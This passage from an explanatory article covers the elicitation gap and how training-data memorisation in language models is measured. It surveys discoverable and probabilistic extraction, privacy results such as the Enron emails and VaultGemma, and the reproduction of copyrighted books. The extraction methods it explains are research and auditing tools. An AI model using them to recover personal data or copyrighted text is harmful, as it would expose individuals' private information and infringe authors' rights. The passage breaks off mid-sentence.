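# What a language model has learned and what one prompt shows: measuring the elicitation gap

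## What is the difference between having learned a text and being able to repeat it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large amount of text and writes new text in response to a prompt. It can have learned a poem, a fact or a skill and still fail to show it when given one simple prompt. Elicitation is any method of getting a model to show what it has learned, such as other prompts, repeated attempts, tools or further training. The elicitation gap is the best result found with a stated set of these methods minus the result from one simple prompt. The gap matters because many claims about what a model contains or cannot do are based on only a few prompts.

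### How a model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its weights are a very large collection of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts the training texts well. Given an input text, called a prompt, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A decoding procedure then picks one token and appends it to the prompt, and the model repeats the computation for the next token.

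Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the same prompt gives the same output every time, apart from small hardware effects. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so outputs vary from run to run even though the weights stay fixed.

A base model has learned only to continue text. A chat model is the same model after further training to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Given a line of verse, a base model tends to continue it, while a chat model may answer it as a message. Companies also add filters to their chat models, which can keep a text the model has learned from reaching the user.

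### Memorisation, extraction, regurgitation, reconstruction

Most of what a model learns from a training text is general, such as grammar, style and which words go together. But sometimes a model memorises a text, which means its weights encode that specific text, so that the model gives it unusually high probability. Lemley and Cooper compare the result to a loaded die that lands on 3 in 95% of throws.

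In one experiment, Llama 3.1 70B, a non-chat model whose weights Meta lets anyone download, was prompted with a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and generated a near-exact copy of the entire 304-page book. The match was 99.2%, and most of the differences were formatting or American spelling. The same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Llama's training data. Prompts of various lengths produced plausible prose but no near-verbatim passages. That prose did name the book's narrator, James Stark, and use the nickname Sandman Slim, neither of which was in the prompt. So the model had learned something about the novel, from the book itself or from pages about it. The experiment doesn't show whether the weights also encode Kadrey's sentences.

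Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay for readers who want to know whether the law should treat a model as a copy, separate four terms that people often run together:

- **Memorisation**: someone could recover an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of a specific training text from the model, by any means.
- **Reconstruction**: the recovery itself, by whatever means. Prompting is one of them.
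- **Regurgitation**: the model generates such a copy in its output, whether or not the user wanted one.
- **Extraction**: a user sets out to get the copy, and succeeds.

Memorisation happens during training and is a property of the weights, while regurgitation and extraction happen in the output. Every extraction is therefore evidence of memorisation, but a model may have memorised a text that nobody has managed to extract. The definition is hard to disprove because the words "by any means" include methods that nobody has invented yet.

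Other writers draw these distinctions differently. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) collects about ten definitions of memorisation. Several depend on what a particular kind of prompt produces, while "counterfactual" memorisation compares a model that trained on the text with one that did not. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) uses "reconstruction" in another sense, to mean completing a predictable pattern, such as a chapter index. A model can do this perfectly for a sequence that was never in its training data.

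A model can sometimes repeat a text only because the prompt supplied it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave a chat model 3,000 passages of training text and told it to repeat them. As a negative control, they did the same with 3,000 passages from outside its training data, which it could not have learned. The model copied both sets at equal rates, so success at this task is no evidence of memorisation. The economist Tyler Cowen raised a broader objection when the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over reproduced articles. He replied that a toothpick infringes too, because if you measure it finely enough and convert the length into letters, you can find any article you like. On this view, the text comes from the prompt and not from the model. That objection fails when a prompt of a few words yields 300 pages of a particular novel, because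 the prompt did not contain those pages.

### Three different quantities

It helps to distinguish what the weights encode, what some method can bring out, and what one simple prompt brings out, because these can differ greatly. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues computed the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gives to each passage of *The Da Vinci Code* when the prompt is the text just before it. As a control, they used a book that the same author published after the model's training ended. They removed the control's quotations from older works and set the threshold at the highest score among its remaining passages. Passages covering 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* scored above that threshold, which is good evidence that the model memorised them.

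Passages covering only 12.3% of the book were probable enough to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A passage at the threshold has a probability of about 10⁻²¹. A tester would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, which at a thousand per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Such a passage has had a measurable effect on the weights, but plain repeated sampling from that prompt will not produce it.

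### Defining the gap

Let *E* be the set of elicitation methods that someone has tried, *e*₀ the simple prompt (which belongs to *E*), and *S*(*e*) the measured success of method *e*, such as the share of poems reproduced. The elicitation gap is

$$G = \max_{e \in E} S(e) - S(e_0)$$

Suppose a base model has trained on 20 poems. It produces 2 of them when asked by title and completes 12 when given the first line. Asking by title therefore has a score *S*(*e*₀) of 0.10, and giving the first line has a score of 0.60. The elicitation gap *G* is the difference, 0.50.

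One poem appears when the prompt is its first line but not when the prompt asks for it by title. The successful continuation shows that the weights encode the rest of the poem, because the prompt contained only one line and the model would not produce the other thirteen by chance. The failure shows only that this request does not elicit the poem. Perhaps the training data seldom had a request followed by the poem, and the model continued the request with more requests. Someone who ran only the title prompt would have the same evidence for this poem as for one the model had never been trained on.

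Eight poems appear under neither method. They may be absent from the weights or need a different prompt. Suppose the tester adds the poet's name to the first line, and three of the eight appear along with the earlier twelve. *G* rises to 0.65, though the model has not changed. Adding a method to *E* can raise the maximum but never lower it, so *G* is a lower bound on what the simple prompt misses. A gap of zero means only that no method in *E* did better than the simple prompt.

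The lower bound holds only if the method does not supply the answer. A prompt that contains the poem and asks the model to repeat it would score 1.00 even if the poem was written after the model was trained. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, would also score well if the examples were the poems themselves.

Real models do not all behave like the invented one. D'Souza and Mimno (2023), in *The Chatbot and the Canon*, tried three prompts on 240 English-language poems, counting a poem as retrieved if the output was within an edit distance of 30% of its length. The chat models of the day did worst with the bare first line:

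| Prompt | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Request by title and poet | 71 | 9 |
| Request by first line and poet | 72 | 10 |
| First line alone | 26 | 4 |

Given only "I, too, sing America", Google's PaLM made up a poem about amber waves of grain. Asked for the Langston Hughes poem that begins with those words, it gave the right one. The gap depends as much on the choice of the simple prompt, *e*₀, as on the choice of *E*. ChatGPT's gap is 46 poems out of 240, or 19 percentage points, if the simple prompt is the bare first line, but only one poem if it is the request by title.

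Two models without chat training, Pythia and GPT-2, retrieved nothing with any of the prompts. But there is some evidence that base models are better at plain continuation. In *GhazalBench*, Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) tested models on the next line of Shakespeare's sonnets. The base version of Gemma2-9B completed 20.6% of lines and its instruction-tuned version 4.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 8.3% and 2.0%. The base models were given only Shakespeare's name and the first line, while the tuned models were given an instruction, so the prompt may account for part of the difference. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh call the result preliminary. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a similar problem with elicitation generally, which is that methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another.

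### Why start with verbatim text

A tester checking for a memorised text has the original and can compare the output with it character by character. Long matches are also very unlikely to occur by chance, as *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) shows. If a model assigns 90% probability to each correct token, which is already very high, the chance of sampling 50 in a row is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. For 100 tokens it is about 0.003%.

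Short matches can overstate memorisation. Cooper and colleagues (2026) prompted a base model, OLMo 2 32B, with passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data and from entries dated after that data ended. When the target was the next 10 tokens, greedy decoding matched 7.54% of the training passages, while the later passages gave a false-positive rate of 1.84%. Ordinary predictability could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation. With 50 tokens, the length used in the standard test, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out not to be a clean control.

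The evidence is weaker when a test doesn't require exact wording. Kalhor and Yaghoobzadeh gave models the first verse of a couplet by the Persian poet Hafez. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced the second verse 44.5% of the time, but picked it from three candidates 92.9% of the time. The 48-point difference is not an elicitation gap, because *S* differs between the two tasks. Guessing scores 33% on the choice and practically nothing on the completion, and a model might choose correctly from style or theme without having memorised the verse.

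A model can also have learned grammar that asking does not bring out, and grammar is closer to a skill than a memorized text is. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares a chat model's accuracy on grammar when researchers measure it from the model's probabilities with its accuracy when they ask through the chat interface. For Google's Gemma 3 models, in the languages with the most resources, accuracy measured from the probabilities was higher by 0.473 in the smallest model and by only 0.070 in the largest.

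For skills such as programming or planning, the analogy weakens further. There is usually no single correct output and no clean negative control, since a model can solve a problem it has never seen by combining things it has learned. More time, tools or fine-tuning may build a new ability as well as uncover an existing one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says there will always be some way to improve a model's performance further, which leaves "no clear boundary" on how much elicitation to do. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities in models long after release. A capability score is still a lower bound on what the model can do with more help, but when more help raises the score, it is much less clear how much of the added ability was already in the weights.

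## What does the standard one-prompt test of memorisation measure?

The usual test for memorised text gives the model the start of a training passage and checks whether the model continues with the rest. Researchers call this discoverable extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes it as the most common way to quantify memorisation, both in research and in the reports that accompany new models. The standard version has four steps:

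1. Take 100 consecutive tokens from a text in the training data.
2. Use the first 50 tokens, the prefix, as the prompt.
3. Let the model produce 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Compare them with the real next 50 tokens, the suffix, and count a success only if every token matches.

The tester repeats this for *N* passages and reports the share of successes:

$$\text{memorisation rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\hat{s}_i = s_i]$$

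Here *s*ᵢ is the true suffix of passage *i*, *ŝ*ᵢ is the model's continuation of its prefix, and the bracket equals 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. A continuation with 49 correct tokens scores 0, the same as one with none. Each passage needs only one run because the decoding is greedy. The suffix is fairly long because very short matches are common in ordinary writing (*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, 2026).

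### Where the test came from

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, set out to show that large models memorise individual texts. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, generate a large amount of text, ranked the outputs by signs of memorisation, and checked 1,800 of them with the model's creators. More than 600 were word-for-word training text. The paper defined a string as extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of some prefix. But the paper had no systematic way to find that prefix, and 600 examples from 40 gigabytes of training data gave a very loose lower bound of 0.00000015% on the share of the data memorised.

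In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Carlini, Lee and colleagues used the obvious prefix, the text that comes just before the string in the training data. This requires access to that data, so they worked mainly with GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte dataset. Testing every passage would have taken one processor more than 30 years, so they drew samples. One was random, and another balanced passages by how often they occur, because a random sample includes very few of the passages that occur hundreds of times. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) called text found this way "discoverable", to distinguish it from text that someone could extract without the training data.

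In the balanced sample, a model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the suffixes. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so the researchers ran the same prompts through GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web pages. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the suffixes, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones. Its successes were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. So most of GPT-Neo's successes came from memorisation rather than better prediction.

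Success also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies of a sequence. Given a 150-token prefix, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters reproduced 53.6% of the sequences that occurred 100 times. When the prefix grew from 50 to 450 tokens, the share of suffixes reproduced by the largest model (6 billion parameters) rose from 33% to 65%.

These percentages are high because the balanced sample contains so much repeated text. In a random sample of 1,000-token passages, the 6-billion-parameter model reproduced the last 50 tokens 7% of the time, and the largest GPT-2 did so 2% of the time. From such comparisons, Carlini and colleagues estimated that at least 1% of the Pile (about 8 gigabytes of text) was extractable from the larger model but not from GPT-2.

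Larger models reproduce more of their training data than smaller ones in the same family, but this trend does not hold between families. Meta trained its OPT models on data that overlapped with the Pile, yet the 66-billion-parameter version reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, which has 125 million parameters. This may be because OPT's developers removed duplicates from its training data, but the data also differed from the Pile in other ways, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

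### What a published rate averages over

Developers report the memorisation rate mainly as a privacy check, since text that a model can repeat may include someone's personal details. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Google, cites earlier reports on Google's and Meta's models that did the same. The test takes little compute, and developers have the training data, which outsiders usually lack. A developer that uses the same method for years can also compare its models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives a much lower rate for Google's newer models than for its older ones. Google also ran a detector over the memorised outputs of Gemma 3 and the Gemini 2 models and found no personal information. The report on the first *Gemma* (2024) had found some potentially personal data.

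For the largest Llama 3 model, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives memorisation rates of 1.13% for its shorter test passages (*n* = 50) and 3.91% for its longer ones (*n* = 1000). Both are averages, weighted by how common each kind of text is in the training data. Such an average can be low even when the model reproduces much of the text that is repeated often. Suppose a tester samples a million passages, of which 999,000 occur once and 1,000 occur hundreds of times. If the model reproduces none of the rare passages and half of the common ones, the rate is 0.05%. That rate is almost no help in judging whether the model reproduces a much-copied news article.

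The choice of passages can change the measured rate even when the model stays the same. When Google tested the first Gemma with the method it had used for its older PaLM models, Gemma's rates were much lower than PaLM's because Gemma's training data overlapped less with PaLM's. With a different estimate, the two families memorised at comparable rates.

Some developers have designed tests to address this problem. *Apertus* (2025), which presents an open Swiss model, planted passages from Project Gutenberg books in the training data, each a known number of times, and then tested 500-token suffixes. The overlap between output and original stayed at the level of unrelated Gutenberg texts, however often the passage had occurred. This is better evidence about repeated text than a random sample can give. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a collection of Portuguese web pages, used random documents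 but also compared a model trained further on the collection with the model it started from. Given the first half of a document, the models continued with six or fewer correct words in over 99% of cases, and the two did about the same.

The rate also doesn't show how often ordinary users would see memorised text, because they rarely type 50 tokens of a training document. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared training prefixes with everyday sentences on three open models. Between 0.14% and 0.52% of outputs after training prefixes were complete copies of at least 50 tokens of training text, compared with at most 0.03% after everyday sentences. But in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the models reproduced about as much training text with no prompt as with training prefixes, or more. Most of it was duplicated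 licences, code and templates.

### What a failed match leaves open

A passage can fail the test and still be in the weights. A longer prefix or sampling might bring it out. Cooper and Grimmelmann cite a case in which the rate was 1.3% with greedy decoding and as high as 9.04% with sampling. The model may also continue with a different piece of training text, because the same prefix can occur in several places. For passages with 100 copies, Carlini and colleagues found that 15.8% of the outputs matched the expected suffix, while 32.6% occurred somewhere in the training data. The standard test counts outputs that match only other training text as failures.

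A rate of zero over a large sample looks like stronger evidence, and *VaultGemma* (2025) reports one. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters, from the start with differential privacy, which limits how much any single piece of training data can affect the finished model. The developers took about a million training passages, spread uniformly across their data sources, gave the model 50 tokens from each and compared its output with the next 50. They found no exact matches and none within an edit distance of 10%. Every earlier Gemma model had shown some memorisation on this test.

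Many passages in the training data could pass the test even though none of the million sampled did. If the sample had been a simple random draw, the true rate could be as high as 3 in a million at 95% confidence. The training data holds 13 trillion tokens, or 130 billion passages of 100 tokens, so up to 390,000 of them could pass.

The privacy guarantee adds more, but only for some text. It compares a model trained on a dataset *D* with one trained on *D′*, the same dataset without one sequence of 1,024 tokens. For any outcome, such as "the finished model completes this passage",

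$$P(\text{outcome} \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{outcome} \mid D') + \delta$$

For VaultGemma, ε is at most 2.0 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If no model could guess a passage, such as a long random code, a model trained without it has practically no chance of completing it, so the chance for a model trained with it is at most about δ.

The guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate, however, so it weakens when a passage occurs in several of them. Applying the inequality once for each of *k* sequences turns δ into δ(*e*^(*k*ε) − 1)/(*e*^ε − 1), which grows quickly:

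| Training sequences that contain the passage | Upper limit on the chance that the model completes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 9 billion |
| 5 | about 1 in 2.6 million |
| 10 | about 1 in 120 |
| 13 or more | no limit |

The same text often recurs in web data. A software licence may appear on thousands of pages. VaultGemma's developers also sampled some documents up to seven times.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi ran a test similar to Google's, but with passages from a public benchmark instead of a random sample. The benchmark's makers had selected passages from the Pile that they considered likely to be memorised. By their description, each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, has only one possible continuation there, and doesn't simply repeat itself. On 14,460 such passages, VaultGemma reproduced 7.6%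 of the suffixes exactly. Llama 3.2 1B, a model of about the same size without the privacy training, reproduced 10.7%, and Gemma 2 2B, which is larger but has a similar training recipe, reproduced 10.9%. With 75-token suffixes, VaultGemma's rate fell to 4.3%.

The two results do not conflict, because Google's figure is an estimate for training text in general and the new one is for passages that are unusually easy to extract. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the new figure does not break the guarantee, because the guarantee does not cover text that occurs in many sequences. The privacy training seems to help even with these passages, since the rate is about 30% lower than Gemma 2's.

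It is less clear how much of the 7.6% is memorisation. Google has not confirmed that the Pile was in VaultGemma's training data, and the study has no negative control, so some of the suffixes may be predictable. The repetition counts are also uncertain. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025), which used a subset of what appears to be the same benchmark, describes its passages as occurring only once in the Pile. If the guarantee holds, five copies of each passage would not be enough to explain about 1,100 matches on unpredictable text, so many of the passages were either much more common in VaultGemma's data than in the Pile or partly predictable.

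At least one match is hard to explain as prediction. Given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, VaultGemma produced the second half correctly. The chance of guessing 20 such characters is less than 1 in 10²⁴. This example shows that a model can have a 0% rate on a random sample and still have memorised some text.

### What a successful match leaves open

A model can complete a passage word for word even if its training data contained no exact copy of that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then prompted it with the first 25 tokens of every training document. In 151,598 cases, it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They removed every exact copy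 of those 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them.

To find out why some sequences survived, the researchers searched the training data for text similar to a few randomly chosen ones, and each time they found near-copies that the exact filter had missed. Other surviving sequences were predictable patterns. With a much stricter filter, which removed any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a completed sequence, only about 1% survived, and these were mostly patterns.

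*What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025), a set of slides on the experiment, gives an example of each kind. After the exact deletion, the new model still continued "I still have a dream" with the next words of Martin Luther King's speech, which many pages quote in slightly different forms. After the stricter filter, it made up a different line. It continued "Part I, Part II, Part III" correctly in both cases, because being able to count in Roman numerals is enough to do that.

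Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, as part of a larger training run on 210 billion tokens. Their model completed 74.4% of the experiment's sequences without having trained on exact copies of them.

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching models a text without ever showing it to them whole. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 altered copies of each, and fine-tuned models on the copies. In one version, they replaced half of the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each copy. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original exactly. A search of the training data would not have found the text, though the copies together contained all of it.

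How much this weakens the test depends on what counts as having been in the training data. Cooper and colleagues argue that near-copies should count, because the model has trained on the content despite small differences in spelling or formatting. On that view, most of the 40% are genuine cases of memorisation, and calling extraction unreliable evidence goes too far. This seems right if the question is whether the weights encode a certain wording. But a newspaper needs more than a match to prove that a developer used the newspaper's own web page, since the model could have learned the text from quotations or copies on other sites.

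Predictable text is a problem on either view. In *Guess or Recall?* (AAAI 2026), Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier tried to separate it from the rest. They studied passages from which the Pythia models, another open family trained on the Pile, reproduce a 32-token suffix exactly when given the 32-token prefix. They labelled a passage "Guess" if it follows a repeating or counting template, or if its prefix and suffix share about half of their wording by standard overlap measures. They labelled the others "Recall". One "Guess" passage, with only two copies in the Pile, is computer code that draws a row of arrows, with a number that goes up by one on each line. One "Recall" passage, from a news article about the Germanwings plane crash, has 783 copies.

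To check that the labels reflect a real difference inside the model, Dentan and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages as guessed, recalled or non-memorised from the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The networks' F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 89.0% on the worst class. With the four categories from *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, it was only 64.7%. The gap remained after they adjusted for four categories being harder to tell apart than three. Guessed passages depended more on the model's lower layers, where repetitions in the text show up directly, and recalled passages depended more on its top layers.

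The experiment covers only one family of models. It also doesn't show that a model could have completed each "Guess" passage without training on it, because the labels were based on text overlap, not on retraining the model without those passages. But it gives a reason to doubt that models memorise many passages after seeing them only a few times. The passages that seemed to show this, such as the arrow-drawing code, often looked like guesses in the attention weights.

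A simpler check, from *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), divides the suffix's probability given its prefix by its probability without the prefix. For a common phrase such as "United States of America", the ratio is low because the phrase is likely even without the prefix. For a counting sequence, it would be high because the prefix makes the suffix easy to predict. The ratio can rule out common phrases, but it cannot show whether the model recalled a passage or guessed it from the prefix.

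## How much more text appears when the same prompt is run many times?

Greedy decoding can miss a memorised passage because of a single token. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia 12B. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of a training passage. The true token ranked first at each of the next 36 positions, but second at position 87. Greedy decoding took the first-ranked token there, the output never returned to the passage, and the passage failed the standard test. If the true token is chosen at position 87, every remaining token of the suffix ranks first. With sampling, the model therefore has a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix in a single try.

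The true suffix was more probable than the one that greedy decoding produced. This can happen because greedy decoding compares single tokens, not whole continuations. Suppose the wrong token has a probability of 60% and the right one 30%. If the right token has only one likely continuation, that continuation has a probability of nearly 30%, whereas if the wrong token has ten equally likely continuations, each has a probability of 6%.

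The token that greedy decoding gets wrong may be part of a fact, such as a date. In a Wikipedia entry on the Japanese handball player Yoshihiro Nikawadori, greedy decoding produced 1984 for the year of the Summer Olympics where the true text has 1988, but sampling gives the exact text in 9.09% of tries. Someone who ran the prompt once with greedy decoding would conclude that the model had the date wrong.

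### The chance of at least one success

Hayes and colleagues replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. A passage is (*n*, *p*)-discoverably extractable if *n* independent tries with the same prefix produce the exact suffix at least once with a probability of at least *p*. The extraction probability, *p_z*, is the chance of success in one try. One try fails with probability 1 − *p_z*, and all *n* tries fail with probability (1 − *p_z*)ⁿ. The condition is therefore

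$$1-(1-p_z)^n \ge p$$

To find the number of tries, move the terms around to get (1 − *p_z*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *p* and take logarithms. The logarithm of 1 − *p_z* is negative, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

The passage from Pythia 12B needs 4 tries for an even chance of appearing and 14 for a 90% chance. Less probable passages need many more:

| Extraction probability | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 90% chance | Tries for a 99.9% chance |
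|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 14 | 40 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 6,905 |

The same reasoning applies to pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds.

The tries can come from many people. If a million people each send a prompt that has a 0.1% chance of producing a memorised passage, about 1,000 of them will see it. A realistic *n* also depends on whether the person can check the outputs. Someone looking for a phone or credit card number can test each candidate, so one success in a thousand tries may be enough, but someone who wants the next paragraph of an unfamiliar novel has no way to tell which of the thousand outputs is the real one.

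### Finding the probability without sampling

A tester who has the text and the model's weights can compute *p_z* without generating anything. The probability of a suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the true text up to that point. For a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix,

$$p_z = \prod_{t=51}^{100} P(z_t \mid z_1,\dots,z_{t-1})$$

The tester gives the model all 100 tokens at once. At every position, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the tester looks up the probability of the actual next token. Because the tester already knows the tokens, one pass through the model gives all 50 probabilities, whereas ordinary generation has to go step by step. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities, because a product of many small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately. For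 the passage from Pythia 12B, 16.2% corresponds to an average (geometric mean) of 96.4% per token.

The tester applies the sampling settings to the probabilities before multiplying them. One pass can therefore give *p_z* for several settings, and for other prefix and suffix lengths too. To check the method, Hayes and colleagues had Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations of each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the formula.

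This shortcut works only for one exact target. Allowing even one changed token in a 50-token suffix adds about 1.6 million targets for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The shortcut also requires the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude among the models whose public interfaces return only text, so outsiders testing these models have to sample their outputs.

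*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same definition to models that fill in the tokens of a text over several steps rather than writing from left to right. For these models, *p_z* is the product of each token's probability at the step when the model fills it in.

### The Enron emails

Hayes and colleagues applied the method to 10,000 passages from the emails of the energy company Enron, which are part of the Pile. They used top-40 sampling, which draws each token from the 40 most probable ones, in proportion to their probabilities. Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% of the suffixes with greedy decoding and at most 9.04% with repeated sampling. For Pythia 12B, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. If repeated sampling is the only method added to the simple prompt, the elicitation gap is 7.74 percentage points for the smaller model and 13 for the larger one.

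The rates stop rising because top-40 sampling gives every token outside the top 40 a probability of zero, so a suffix containing even one such token will never appear, however many times the prompt is run. With Pythia 2.8B, this ruled out about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes, and the maximum of 9.04% is in effect the share that top-40 sampling allows. Liu and colleagues also found a ceiling, of about 1.5%, for Llama 3.1 8B on web pages from the Pile, even with 100,000 tries. In their sample, one token in the true text ranked 126,122nd.

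When sampling instead uses the full vocabulary, every text has some probability above zero, so with unlimited tries the rate would reach 100% for any model and any text, including text written after the model was trained. A maximum rate therefore depends heavily on the sampling settings and means little without the number of tries.

Much of the increase in the Enron test appears only after a very large number of tries. Even after 500,000 tries with Pythia 2.8B, only 4.4% of the suffixes had at least a 90% chance of appearing. The rest of the 9.04% are suffixes that the model could produce but that hardly anyone would ever see. With 100 tries and no top-40 limit, about 250 of the 10,000 suffixes, or 2.5%, were almost sure to appear. This is about twice the greedy rate, and that twofold increase is a fairer guide to what a patient user might find than the sevenfold increase at the maximum.

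With so many tries, the model might also produce a suffix it never memorised. As a negative control, Hayes and colleagues ran the same measurement on 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that Pythia had not trained on. After 500,000 tries, 0.3% of these suffixes had a 90% chance of having appeared, compared with 4.4% for Enron. When they required only a 10% chance, the control rate stayed practically zero until the number of tries passed 50,000. Chance therefore explains little of the result at any realistic number of tries. The comparison is rough, though, because emails from a spam dataset may be more or less predictable than those of Enron employees.

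The Wikipedia test of OLMo 2 32B in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* had a more closely matched control. Cooper and colleagues also ran this test with *p_z* instead of greedy decoding, and set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of the control passages would pass. After they subtracted those expected false positives, 2.64% of the training suffixes still counted as memorised, about three and a half times the greedy rate of 0.74%. Predictability is a much less likely explanation for this result.

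### When one greedy run overstates the risk

The greedy rate can overstate how much text appears in a small number of sampled tries. If every token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 90%, greedy decoding produces the suffix every time, but a user who samples would need 135 tries for an even chance of seeing it.

The Enron results show the same effect. For Pythia 2.8B, the share of suffixes with at least an even chance of appearing (*p* = 0.5) reached the greedy rate of 1.3% only after more than 17 tries (*n*). Reaching that rate for suffixes that were nearly certain to appear (*p* = 0.999) took more than 169 tries. With fewer than 10 tries and a high *p*, the rate was close to zero. Many products use sampling, so a developer's published greedy rate may overstate how much training text one user sees in a short session and understate how much a million users see in total.

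The choice of measure can also change which of two models a developer would pick as safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate on the Enron emails than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that also trained on the Pile. With sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of tries the researchers compared.

Greedy decoding misses more training text when the model has memorized more of it. The difference between the greedy and sampled rates grew with model size and, in tests on repeated phone numbers, with the number of copies in the training data. At *p* = 0.9, Pythia 1B needed 150 tries to exceed its greedy rate, while Pythia 12B needed 40.

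### Two hundred books

All of these rates are averages over passages from many documents, but a novelist or publisher usually wants to know about one book. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, first posted in 2025 and since extended, Cooper and colleagues computed extraction probabilities throughout 200 books for 14 models with downloadable weights, none of them chat models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. The researchers drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 themselves, including bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

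For each book, they took the first 100 tokens and computed *p_z* for the last 50 given the first 50, with top-40 sampling. They repeated this every 10 characters to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* gave about 27,000 overlapping stretches. The overlap is useful because nobody outside the company knows where the training process divided the text, and a passage may be easier to extract from one starting point than from another.

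A suffix counted as extracted if *p_z* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one extracted suffix. This measure is generous because each character lies in many suffixes and only one of them has to be extracted.

The threshold is strict. When the researchers tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended, only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. In one of these books, the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no other suffix reached even a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, on *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The only suffixes that passed were quotations found all over the web, such as verses from the King James Bible and a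 line from a speech by Barack Obama. A suffix that passes is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, though the model may have memorised it from a source other than that copy of the book.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised more than any other model in the study. Its coverage was about 96.3% for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and 49.1% for *The Alchemist*, and it had memorised effectively all of Orwell's *1984*. Coverage of *Sandman Slim* was below 0.4%. The number of tries mattered a great deal for some of these results and hardly at all for others:

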